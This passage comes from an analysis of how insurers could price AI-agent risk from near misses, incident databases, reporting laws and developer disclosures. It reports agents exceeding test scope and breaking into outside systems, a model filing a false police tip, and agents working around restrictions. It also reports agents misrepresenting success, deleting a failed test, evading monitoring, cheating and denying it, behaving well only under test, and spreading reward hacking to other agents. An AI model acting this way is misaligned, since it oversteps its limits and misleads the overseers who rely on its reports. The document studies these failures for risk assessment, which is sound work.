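A single entry can also cover many events. *AI-Driven Insurance Claim Denials Lead to Harm and Lawsuits in the US* (2026) covers wrongful denials of medical and property claims, several deaths and the resulting lawsuits. A count of entries would give it the same weight as an entry about one deleted database.

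Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged the OECD's data with the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository. After removing duplicates and OECD entries without harm, they had 9,001 incidents from 2016 to September 2026, 68% of them from the OECD's monitor. They warn that the databases depend on media coverage, which favours large, English-speaking companies. They could match 1,901 of the incidents to the filings of companies registered with the American securities regulator, but the companies had reported only 33 of these (1.7%). Five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) accounted for 76% of the matched incidents.

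A typical insurance customer is less famous. If a regional wholesaler's AI agent pays the wrong supplier, the local paper probably won't hear about it, and if a control blocks the payment, no paper will cover it.

Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* is newer and more useful to an underwriter. It covers only AI agents and includes near misses. Each record must quote a source that the registry's staff have retrieved. Staff note who acted, what the agent could access, whether a safeguard held and whether real harm followed, and they never count a researcher's demonstration as harm. This format is close to the right one, since the aviation evidence suggested that a near-miss report needs to state which safeguard stopped the event. But the registry can include only events that somebody has disclosed.

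Public records are better for listing the ways losses can happen than for estimating how often they do. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) compares 10,037 public cyber incidents with its list of ways an AI agent could cause a loss, and all but one fit. That may mean the list is complete, or only that its categories are broad. The paper doesn't treat the result as evidence of how often agents will cause claims.

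### Lawsuits, claims and annual reports

Lawsuits are closer to what an insurer pays for, but most involve parts of the AI industry other than deployers. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which deployers "barely register". Deployers may rarely appear because they are safe, or because their failures stay private, end in quiet settlements or have not reached court yet.

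Court opinions and incident databases also cover different failures. *Visible to the Court* (2026) compares incidents from the AI Incident Database with the opinions of US federal courts. Failures and limitations of AI systems made up 26% of the incidents but had no clear counterpart among the opinions. Discrimination accounted for about 15% of incidents, and similar topics for under 5% of opinions. Federal opinions are a narrow sample because they leave out state courts and most settlements. Still, an insurer relying on them would find the least information about system failures and limitations, the category most relevant to AI agents.

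Insurers' own claims files probably contain more. *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns* (Rosanes, 2026) reports Allianz's view that confirmed AI claims understate the true exposure, because other losses go unrecognised in cyber, directors' and liability claims. An insurer could reread its recent files and mark the claims in which an AI system played a part. This would not uncover near misses, but it would provide some losses to test them against.

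Listed companies also have to tell American investors about material risks, including those from AI. Allmendinger and colleagues looked at 1,901 incidents and checked whether the company involved had warned of that kind of failure. In half of them, the company mentioned the risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing.

The record is better for system failures, such as errors, breakdowns and successful attacks. The share of these failures that companies never disclosed fell from 61% in 2016–2019 to 19% in 2024–2026. But companies had warned in advance of only 24% of incidents involving systems they merely deployed, compared with 58% for systems they supplied. Only about 1% of all incidents led a company to revise its warning to mention what had happened. An underwriter can therefore learn from a filing what kinds of failure a customer worries about, but rarely whether the customer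 had one last year.

### What the law makes companies report

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report *serious incidents* to the authorities. According to Sidhu and colleagues, these are events that lead to:

- death or serious harm to health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights; or
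- serious harm to property or the environment.

Under the EU AI Act, a provider has two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days in other cases. The EU revised the Act's timetable in a 2026 "omnibus" law, so this duty may not yet apply to every high-risk system. The duty does not cover near misses, and the reports go to the authorities, not to the public or insurers.

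California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced, or *frontier*, models to report a *critical safety incident* to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four categories of incident require harm: death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) gives the law's threshold for a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage.

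The fourth category requires no harm. It applies when a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore have to report a precursor, but only one that could lead to a disaster far larger than any AI insurance policy covers.

New York's RAISE Act originally set its own thresholds, including 100 deaths or serious injuries, but the final version uses California's definition. A law Illinois passed in 2026 requires reports within 72 hours. A shorter deadline brings information sooner but doesn't widen the range of events a company must report.

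| Database or law | Would it cover the blocked deletion? |
|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Yes, if somebody makes it public |
| OECD monitor | Only as a hazard, if the press reports it |
| Agent Incident Registry | Yes, if there is a source to quote |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No, because no harm followed |
| California's SB 53 | No, unless the model deceived its developer and materially raised catastrophic risk |
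| New York's RAISE Act | The same as California |

These laws also treat each event separately. Gomez and colleagues point out that SB 53 has no provision for adding up small events. By contrast, EU rules require banks and other financial firms to combine computer incidents that share a root cause. An AI insurer would want the same, because a faulty model update that causes minor problems at 500 customers may never produce one event large enough to report.

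Thresholds for mandatory reporting can exclude serious incidents. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test with inadequate safeguards. California officials said the break-in did not meet the state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026). OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. GovAI adds that the public learned of this and similar events from researchers, government testers, the hacked companies and AI developers' announcements.

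*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November by the China-based World Internet Conference, assesses 24 countries on 22 indicators using public information up to August 31. Only six countries had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, while 16 had them for identifying and monitoring risks and seven for notifying other countries and holding joint exercises.

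Even six may be too high for an insurer's purposes. The indicator combines incident reporting with near-miss sharing, so a country could score well mainly because companies there report harm. According to Sidhu and colleagues, there is no widely adopted system for collecting AI near misses.

### What developers have disclosed

Much of the best information now comes from developers. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, other developers searched their own records and found similar events they had not discovered or disclosed before. *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety Since the Attack on Hugging Face* (Ortutay, 2026) describes "one alarming announcement after another". Some of these events happened before developers went looking for them, so the burst of announcements doesn't prove that models suddenly became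 more dangerous.

Anthropic was one of these developers. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that several of the company's models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models were instructed to attack what they were told was a simulation, and they ran without the safeguards in released products.

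Unlike the public databases, Anthropic could state how many records it had searched. In July it reviewed more than 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests. It later scanned 481 million transcripts and found four incidents, all in tests built by the same partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

To price these incidents, an insurer needs the number of runs in which one was possible, which the total number of transcripts doesn't provide. Dividing the four incidents by all 481 million transcripts gives a rate of one in 120 million. If all four were among the 141,000 cybersecurity records, the rate within that group was about one in 35,000, which is 3,400 times as high. Even that is probably too low, because such an incident could happen only in a test that someone had connected to the internet by mistake. If there were 100 such tests,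 the rate would be one in 25.

Anthropic also assessed the severity in September. It stressed that the models had kept to the exercises they were given, had not hidden what they did and had sometimes tried to stop. It considered such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. This is plausible, but the company was assessing its own product. However, it also reported that when its researchers edited one record to make it clearer that the situation was real, the model still attacked, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm.

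The published cases may be a small fraction of those developers know about. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, relays a September Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had recorded at least tens of thousands of incidents with agents, most with no known real-world harm. By then, the AI Incident Database had published fewer than 1,700 entries in total, covering all kinds of AI. The two totals aren't strictly comparable, because a developer's security team may define an incident much more broadly. But an insurer looking for near misses would want to see events without known harm, and developers apparently have many of them.

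### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, describes actions that Claude models took on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

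In July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. According to Fortune, the police called the two-month delay before Anthropic detected and reported the event "unacceptable".

The false tip did no known damage, but it could be a precursor. A detective might have followed it and questioned an innocent person, who might then have sued. By the time the tip arrived, all of Anthropic's own safeguards had failed, and the only one left was the way the police handled tips, which Anthropic did not control. An underwriter should therefore not count the spam label as evidence that Anthropic's precautions worked.

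The delay also matters for pricing, because an insurer that renewed a policy in August for a firm using the same model could not have known about the event. Two months is still much less time than a claim like the one against Air Canada takes.

Anthropic's disclosure also differs from an insurance customer's report because the event happened at the developer. An insurer could use it to justify changing the average rate for every customer whose agents run on that model, especially if those agents have web access, but not to judge which of two deployers is riskier. Suspending internet access in Anthropic's tests did not protect those customers.

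### Tasks, logs and severity grades

None of these sources gives an insurer the exposure, meaning how many tasks agents carried out and how many of those could have gone wrong in the relevant way. Matias and Zhang write that by early 2026 people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools. Half of the downloaded agents were meant for unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. But the number of tools doesn't measure how much people use them.

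Trout and colleagues use companies' spending on access to leading models as a stand-in for how much the models are used. Since 2023, spending has grown 25-fold while the number of lawsuits over frontier AI has roughly tripled, so lawsuits per dollar have fallen to about 12% of their earlier level. But a dollar doesn't buy a fixed amount of use. If the price of a task halves, the same spending pays for twice as many tasks, and the risk per task falls further than lawsuits per dollar. The average also doesn't show whether customers have switched to longer and riskier tasks. A figure for the whole market can't show whether one customer is safer than another.

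Deployers could use their internal logs to supply much of the missing information, since the logs record both the tasks that agents completed and the commands that a control blocked. But even a complete log omits incidents that monitoring fails to detect. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study by Yan and colleagues (2025) of incidents in generative AI cloud services, in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors detected the rest. An insurer that received only automatic alerts from those services would have missed more than a third of the known incidents, as well as any that nobody noticed.

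The cloud study can't show whether the share is higher or lower for near misses. It could be higher because no affected user reports them, or lower because a permission setting that blocks a command can log the block immediately.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that many of the most consequential failures look like normal work, are spread across several components and build up slowly. For example, an agent might save a false statement in its memory and treat it as fact weeks later, though each step would look ordinary in the log. The paper is a perspective piece with no new data, so it can't show how common such failures are, but it suggests that a log of blocked deletions would reveal only the more conspicuous part of the risk.

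Finally, there is no agreed way to count or grade the recorded events. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether the same failure in many deployments counts as one incident or many.

Severity is harder still. The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates incidents on ten kinds of harm, including physical, financial and privacy harm. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) explains that each kind is rated separately for direct, indirect and inferred harm, for a total of 30 ratings per incident. The ratings are ordinal, so a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. An insurer can't add them up or convert them into dollars without further evidence.

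Such scales can also understate an event that is moderately bad in several ways. Gomez and colleagues tested ten incidents against their own criteria for alerting governments. Regulators had clearly treated the harm as severe in two of them, one involving sexual deepfakes and the other psychological harm to chatbot users. Neither incident scored above level 3 out of 5 on any single kind of harm, and the scale had no way to combine several moderate scores.

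The bigger problem for near misses is that most scales grade the harm that occurred. In one of the ten incidents, a flaw exposed the database of a platform for AI agents. Gomez and colleagues graded the actual harm at 2 to 3, and the harm if someone had exploited the flaw at 4 to 5. A blocked deletion would score close to zero for actual harm, however much the company stood to lose. An underwriter would also need the grade for the worse outcome and an estimate of how likely that outcome was.

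## Can an AI near-miss be given a probability of becoming a loss?

An underwriter could estimate how likely a blocked command was to cause a loss by working through the safeguards one at a time, as the NRC does for a reactor event. The blocked deletion of a production database is a good test case because only two safeguards separate the command from a loss.

### Scoring the blocked deletion

An agent sends the command, and a permission setting stops it. For a loss to follow, the setting would have had to let the command through, and the company would then have had to fail to restore its backup. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the setting is wrong in one of 20 similar deployments and that one restore in ten fails. Then

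conditional loss probability = 1/20 × 1/10 = 0.005

If the loss would cost $20 million, this event represents $100,000 of expected loss. The score would be higher if a safeguard had failed. It would be 0.1 if the setting had let the command through and only the backup had prevented the loss, and 0.05 if the setting had held but the backup was broken.

Nuclear analysts keep a diesel generator's ordinary failure probability even when it worked, because it may not start next time. A permission setting that blocked a command, however, will normally block the same command again unless somebody changes the setting. The 0.005 therefore applies to agents sending this command across many similar deployments. This customer's own risk is lower, at least until an engineer next edits the permissions. The score is more suitable for setting an average price for firms that run the same agent than for setting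 one firm's surcharge.

### Where the numbers could come from

An insurer could get the one in 20 from *configuration audits*, in which an inspector reads the permissions in a sample of deployments and counts the deployments that would let an agent delete production data. It could get the one in ten from *restore tests*, in which companies try to rebuild a database from its backup. Neither method requires an AI failure, so the insurer could collect both figures before it has any claims.

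With small samples, the answer is very uncertain. The table gives approximate 95% ranges.

| Evidence | Setting is wrong | Restore fails | Conditional loss probability | Expected loss per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 20 audits, 1 of 10 restore tests | 0.5%–21% | 1%–38% | 0.0002–0.04 | $4,000–$800,000 |
| 10 of 200 audits, 10 of 100 restore tests | 2.6%–8.7% | 5%–17% | 0.002–0.011 | $40,000–$220,000 |

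Ten times as much evidence narrows the range from a factor of 200 to a factor of between five and six. Even the narrower range is valid only if the sampled firms resemble the customer, and firms that agree to an audit may be more careful than most.

The calculation also assumes that the agent stops trying to delete the database once the setting blocks it. An analyst could check this by running the agent many times on a copy of the system. If the agent finds another way to delete the database in 2% of runs, the score rises to (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02) × 0.10, or about 0.007. If it does so in 20% of runs, the score is 0.024.

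Rates that high do occur in tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to break into a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% range of roughly 10% to 35%), affecting real people and organisations. But the model had internet access, an instruction to attack and none of the cyber safeguards in released products, so an insurer could not apply this rate to an agent that maintains a company's code.

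Estimating the probability of a rare behaviour takes many runs. *SCARCE* (2026) notes that estimating a probability of one in 100,000 to within 10% takes about ten million independent runs. It describes an approach that needs fewer runs because it splits the rare event into a chain of more common ones, much as precursor analysis does. Suppose an agent tries the deletion in one run in 100 and gets around the block in one attempt in 1,000. An analyst could use 10,000 runs to estimate how often the agent tries the deletion, then restart it 100,000 times from the moment of the block to estimate how often it gets around it. This would take 110,000 runs instead of ten million, with an error of about 14% instead of 10%.

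In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) propose a way to estimate the probability of rare events such as a model deleting a production database. They alter the model's weights so that it produces the event more often, then correct for how much less likely the original model was to produce each output. For some events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, but the estimates were still typically off by up to a factor of about 16. The tests used small models, fixed prompts and events that were easy to verify, such as whether certain words appeared. To use the method, an insurer would need access to the model's weights, which developers of closed models rarely give.

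Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, including 622 about destructive actions. An AI classifier rated 3.4% of the complaints as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. That figure is probably much too high to use as the probability that a near miss becomes a loss, because nobody has verified the reports and people rarely post about a command that a permission setting blocked.

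### Published risk assessments for AI

Researchers have begun to adapt nuclear-style risk assessment to AI, but mostly start from imagined scenarios rather than actual near misses. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) asks assessors to trace how a system's abilities could lead to harm, then place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because there is too little failure data for exact probabilities. On such a scale, 0.005 might become "between one in 1,000 and one in 100", which is still a much narrower range than the smaller samples in the table would justify.

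Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) go further and calculate risk numerically in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They multiply how often a chain of events starts, how likely it is to run to the end, and how much harm it does. Experts give a range for each input, and a computer draws thousands of combinations from those ranges to produce a range for the total. The team has applied this method mainly to cyberattacks by criminals who use AI. An insurer could use the same structure for accidents and replace some of the expert guesses with results from audits and restore tests.

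Neither method has a record of real losses to check its results against. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and concluded that there is no agreed best method. They object to the nuclear approach mainly because it assumes engineers can list in advance the ways a system can fail. That assumption is reasonable for a permission setting and a backup, but not for everything an agent with web access might do.

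### A new model every few months

Precursors from an old model may not apply to its replacement. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing modern AI to assessing a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its own assessment that a model's abilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale.

However, much of the score does not depend on the model. The deployer controls the permissions and backups, and replacing the model does not change whether a backup works. An insurer could keep its data on those safeguards and run the old and new models on the same tasks to re-estimate only how often the agent tries something destructive and how often it gets around a block.

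The insurer could also give old precursors less weight. In the earlier gamma-Poisson example, a customer with six precursors in ten deployment-years had an estimated rate of 0.33 per deployment-year. If the insurer counts both the precursors and the deployment-years at half weight because the model has changed, the estimate falls to (4 + 3) ÷ (20 + 5), or 0.28. If it ignores the old record, the estimate returns to the group average of 0.2. The right weight depends on how differently the two models behave in the tests, but nobody yet has the data to calculate it, so the insurer has to use judgement.

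### One model, 500 customers

Adding up conditional loss probabilities gives the average number of losses, but it doesn't show how likely they are to happen together. Suppose 500 deployments each have a one in 1,000 chance of a $20 million loss each year. The insurer would expect an average of one loss every two years. The average would be the same if a faulty model update caused losses at 50 customers once a century, but the insurer would need far more capital because it would have to pay $1 billion in a single year.

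Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Blocking a cheat did not stop the spread, as 34% of agents cheated after seeing an AI reviewer reject a teammate's cheat. A rejected cheat is a near miss, so one near miss can cause another among agents that share their work.

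The shared model also helps with early warning. Suppose an update causes each deployment to attempt a destructive command once every 100 months on average. A single firm would probably wait years to see one. An insurer with 500 such customers could expect five in the first month, or one every six days, and could warn the other customers after the first attempt.

### Safeguards that fail together

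Multiplying 1/20 by 1/10 assumes that wrong settings and failed backups are unrelated, but they may share a cause, as failures at nuclear plants can. If backups fail in half of the deployments with a wrong setting, the score is 0.025. If they fail in all of them, it is 0.05, ten times the original 0.005, even though both overall rates are correct.

Jackson and colleagues say that most current AI risk models assume their inputs are independent, and that this is rarely justified. A model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that could be related. The deletion example has only one pair, and an insurer can test it directly by running restore tests at the firms that failed the permission audit. In the larger sample above, ten firms failed, which is too few for a precise estimate but enough to notice if most of them also have broken backups.

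Good design also makes the safeguards more independent. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that software outside the model decide whether to allow an action. A model that wrongly decides to delete something then can't also approve the deletion. An underwriter could ask whether the agent's login can change its own permissions or reach the backups, and use a much higher score if it can do either.

### Failures that leave no near miss

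Concealment is a harder problem because precursor analysis works only when something visibly goes wrong. An AI system that behaves well when it detects signs of a test, or that hides its mistakes in use, produces the same clean record as a safe system.

Suppose (again with invented figures) that an insurer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous tendency. If a dangerous model wouldn't hide the tendency, it would pass the insurer's tests only 5% of the time, while a safe model would always pass. A clean result would then lower the chance that the model is dangerous to about 0.6%. But if a dangerous model could recognise the tests and pass 95% of the time, a clean result would lower the chance only to 9.5%, and more tests of the same kind would hardly help.

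Evidence from late 2026 suggests that this problem is growing. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, an AISI technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. Anthropic acknowledges in its risk report that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

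The evaluation group METR reviewed the part of that report on *misalignment*, which here means a model acting against its developers' intentions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They thought the evidence was far from enough to rule out misalignment with confidence. They relied solely on Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. Limited ability is a poor basis for an insurer's long-term price, because the next model may be more capable.

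Agents can conceal what they did without being aware of a test. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In about 2% the agent seriously misrepresented its success, and in about 2% it seriously evaded monitoring. In one session, an agent deleted a software test it had failed to convert, then told the user that the tests were converted. Asking the agent does not solve this problem. AISI tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that most would not admit to cheating when asked.

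The best reply is that today's systems mostly leave evidence in the logs even when they hide their mistakes from users. Zhang found the deleted test in the agent's written reasoning. Rein (2026) of METR observes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and reasoning, and that current systems still seem relatively bad at concealment. He cites an OpenAI case in which a monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes. A person began a review three minutes later, but the agent ran for another two and a half hours before anyone stopped it.

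Rein also warns that logs help only if the agent can't tamper with them, so the most useful records come from systems the agent does not control. In another test, AISI accidentally gave a model an impossible task. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's systems, which set off a security alert. AISI reports no damage. An insurer could count such an alert without relying on the model's account of what it did.

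An insurer could also measure how much the monitoring misses. AISI did this by checking its cheating monitor against examples people had identified by hand, though it still treats its results as lower limits. Suppose a deployer plants 50 known errors and its monitor catches 40. If the monitor then records eight real near misses, the true number is probably about ten. But this correction works only if the real errors are as easy to spot as the planted ones, which they aren't when an agent hides them.

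Even a developer's own search can miss cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search for break-ins during tests missed a set of records. Staff came across those records in August while preparing material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. An insurer that had set prices using the July results would have counted only three.

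People can cause a similar problem even when the agent isn't deceptive. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that some failures make people less able to notice them, for example when staff come to trust a system and stop checking its work. As with aviation reports, a falling error count then doesn't mean the agent has improved.

### Cheating rates as a precursor measure

Test results could fill part of the gap, because they don't depend on a deployer's willingness to report. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario that is close to an insurable loss, in which an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

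| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These cheating rates would be useful to an insurer if the headline quotation in Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, is correct. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) offers some evidence, summarising an Anthropic study from August in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. But the study does not link cheating to insurance claims. If premiums were proportional to cheating rates, a firm using Gemini 3.8 Flash would pay 79 times as much as one using GPT-6.2 Astra, and no claims data support that difference.

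The rates also depend heavily on the test. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) cites earlier audits that found cheating in 0.3% of records and 3.4% of successful attempts at cybersecurity tasks. Its own study of 22 models found cheating in 37.1% of successful attempts. Increasingly severe warnings not to cheat cut the models' tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, although they made four models cheat more. A deployer's instructions may therefore matter as much as its choice of model.

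To link cheating rates to losses, an insurer would need to know which model each customer uses, how many tasks the model performs and what permissions it has. The insurer could then check whether customers with high-cheating models have more claims the following year than otherwise similar customers. Suppose one firm in 50 normally has an everyday claim each year, and a high-cheating model doubles that rate. The insurer would need about 1,100 firms in each group for one year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the model also doubled the rate of a catastrophe that normally occurs once in 1,000 deployment-years, detecting that difference would take about 23,500 deployment-years in each group.

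A large insurer, or several that pool their data, could make the first comparison. The second would take so long that the models would be obsolete by the time it was done. Until somebody makes the first comparison, cheating rates are better for deciding which customers need a closer look than for setting a premium.

### Which failures precursors can price

How far an insurer can trust precursors depends mainly on who or what records the failure and whether anyone can test the remaining safeguards.

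| Type of failure | Examples | How an insurer could use precursors |
|---|---|---|
| **Precursors should work:** a control outside the model records each attempt, and the path to a loss is known | Blocked deletions, payments to unapproved accounts, refused logins | Score each event from audits and restore tests, and adjust the price |
| **Precursors might work:** somebody has to search for the failure, or the behaviour changes with the setting | False claims of success, cheating, wrong results that a reviewer catches, hidden instructions from attackers | Compare customers only if they search equally hard, and check the measure against claims |
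| **Precursors should not be trusted:** the failure hides from its observers, or nobody has thought of it | Good behaviour only under test, tampering with logs, false memories that build up slowly, unknown paths to a loss | Raise the price if evidence appears, but give no discount for a clean record |

The same event can belong in different rows. For example, a blocked deletion belongs in the first row if the database's own software records it, but in the last if the agent can edit the log.

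## Reporting schemes that insurers could use

Several research groups and insurers want AI firms to report near misses to a central database, usually modelled on aviation's. An insurer could use such a database to estimate the average risk of a type of deployment. To set a single customer's premium, it would also have to know which reports came from that customer, and customers who expect their reports to raise their premiums have a reason not to report.

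### Learning and punishment

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) reviews incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It describes any reporting scheme by seven design choices. The table shows these choices for aviation's confidential system, the ASRS, and for a scheme for pricing one customer's insurance.

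| Design choice | Options | ASRS | Pricing one customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning or accountability | Learning | Accountability, in effect |
| Who reports to whom | Users, victims, staff, companies, governments | Aviation staff to NASA | Deployer to insurer |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety | Anything that could lead to a claim |
| Stage reached | Hazard, exposure to a hazard, near miss or harm | Mostly hazards and near misses | Near misses and harm |
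| Enforcement | Voluntary or compulsory | Voluntary | A condition of the policy |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential | Known to the insurer |
| What follows | Sharing, publication, audit or penalties | Alerts and de-identified publication | A new price |

The last two columns differ in almost every row. Wei and Heim found that few schemes serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals usually need opposite designs. People won't volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. A premium surcharge of, say, $10,000 for each reported near miss would discourage a deployer from reporting almost as much as a fine would. Wei and Heim suggest a separate scheme for each goal.

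They also found that regulators usually run the compulsory schemes, while agencies without regulatory powers run schemes meant for learning. Regulators can have a reason not to ask for reports that might make their own oversight look bad.

A single scheme may also miss what only certain people know. In the full 2025 version of their paper, Wei and Heim note that the FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers. They cite an estimate that the FAA's systems capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. People are rarely blamed for bird strikes, so AI deployers will probably report a much smaller share of their own mistakes.

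### Who wants a database

In 2023, Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties proposed that AI developers, designers and deployers share near misses through a voluntary, confidential and non-punitive system like aviation's. Shrishak objected that existing AI databases relied on media reports of harm that had already happened. The Federation of American Scientists has since proposed that the US government run a voluntary reporting hub. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, prefers a mix of voluntary and compulsory reporting.

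In July 2026, Trout and colleagues proposed two databases. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that sets standards but doesn't regulate companies, would hold anonymous voluntary reports in one. Insurers would run the other, combining public reports with their customers' private records. The 37 authors include staff of the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, and the developers Anthropic and OpenAI, though not every author endorses every claim.

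Many of those behind the proposal have something to gain from it. AIUC, which led the work, sells insurance to firms that pass its own safety standard, AIUC-1. Fortune (2025) describes the standard as combining existing frameworks with auditable rules for agents. Better data and wider use of such standards would help AIUC's business, and insurers in general would get data that taxpayers had partly paid for. These interests are a reason to be careful with the proposal's forecasts of how much everyone will benefit, though they don't make the proposal wrong.

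Another problem with the proposal is that, by Trout and colleagues' own reasoning, neither database would receive the most embarrassing near misses. They doubt that any voluntary system will persuade developers to share near misses that could damage their reputations, and conclude that governments will have to compel some disclosure. But the compulsory reporting they recommend covers only severe incidents.

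CSIS divides its plan in a similar way. NIST would collect voluntary reports of routine incidents, which CSIS says requires no new law. Congress would make firms report severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. The plan offers firms that report voluntarily a safe harbour like the one pilots get, but the FAA can offer pilots leniency because it imposes the penalties. NIST has no penalties to waive, and CSIS itself says that only legislation can protect reports from lawsuits and freedom-of-information requests. Without that legislation, a deployer would get much less protection than a pilot does. CSIS discloses that Fathom sponsored its research. Fathom, a nonprofit, developed the idea of licensed private verifiers, which CSIS also recommends.

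Schwarcz and Wolff are sceptical of insurers as safety regulators. They expect brokers and customers to press AI insurers to keep their checks light, as happened in cyber insurance, and they want governments to collect the data through compulsory reporting. Their case for compulsory reporting is about harm, however, so a law that followed it closely would still leave out near misses such as a blocked deletion.

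CSIS describes all this as a remarkable consensus. People do seem to agree that somebody should collect more data, but they disagree about who should have to report and whether near misses count. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who opposes a broad duty to report because he thinks it would burden firms, produce little useful information and invite lawsuits. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, which wants compulsory reports of disasters and voluntary reports of near misses, replies that taking part would help a company prove in court that it had acted reasonably. She may be right about some cases, but the lawyers who tell hacked companies not to commission written reports evidently don't expect those reports to help in court.

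| Proposal | Does it cover near misses? | Could an insurer price one customer with it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shrishak | Yes, voluntarily | No, if reports are confidential |
| Trout and colleagues: NIST database | Yes, voluntarily | No, reports are anonymous |
| Trout and colleagues: insurers' database | Yes, if customers share them | Only the insurer that supplied the record |
| CSIS: voluntary track | Yes | No, reports are anonymous |
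| CSIS: compulsory track | No, severe incidents only | Possibly, if insurers may see the names |
| Schwarcz and Wolff | Not clearly | Depends on the law |

### A price for the whole class

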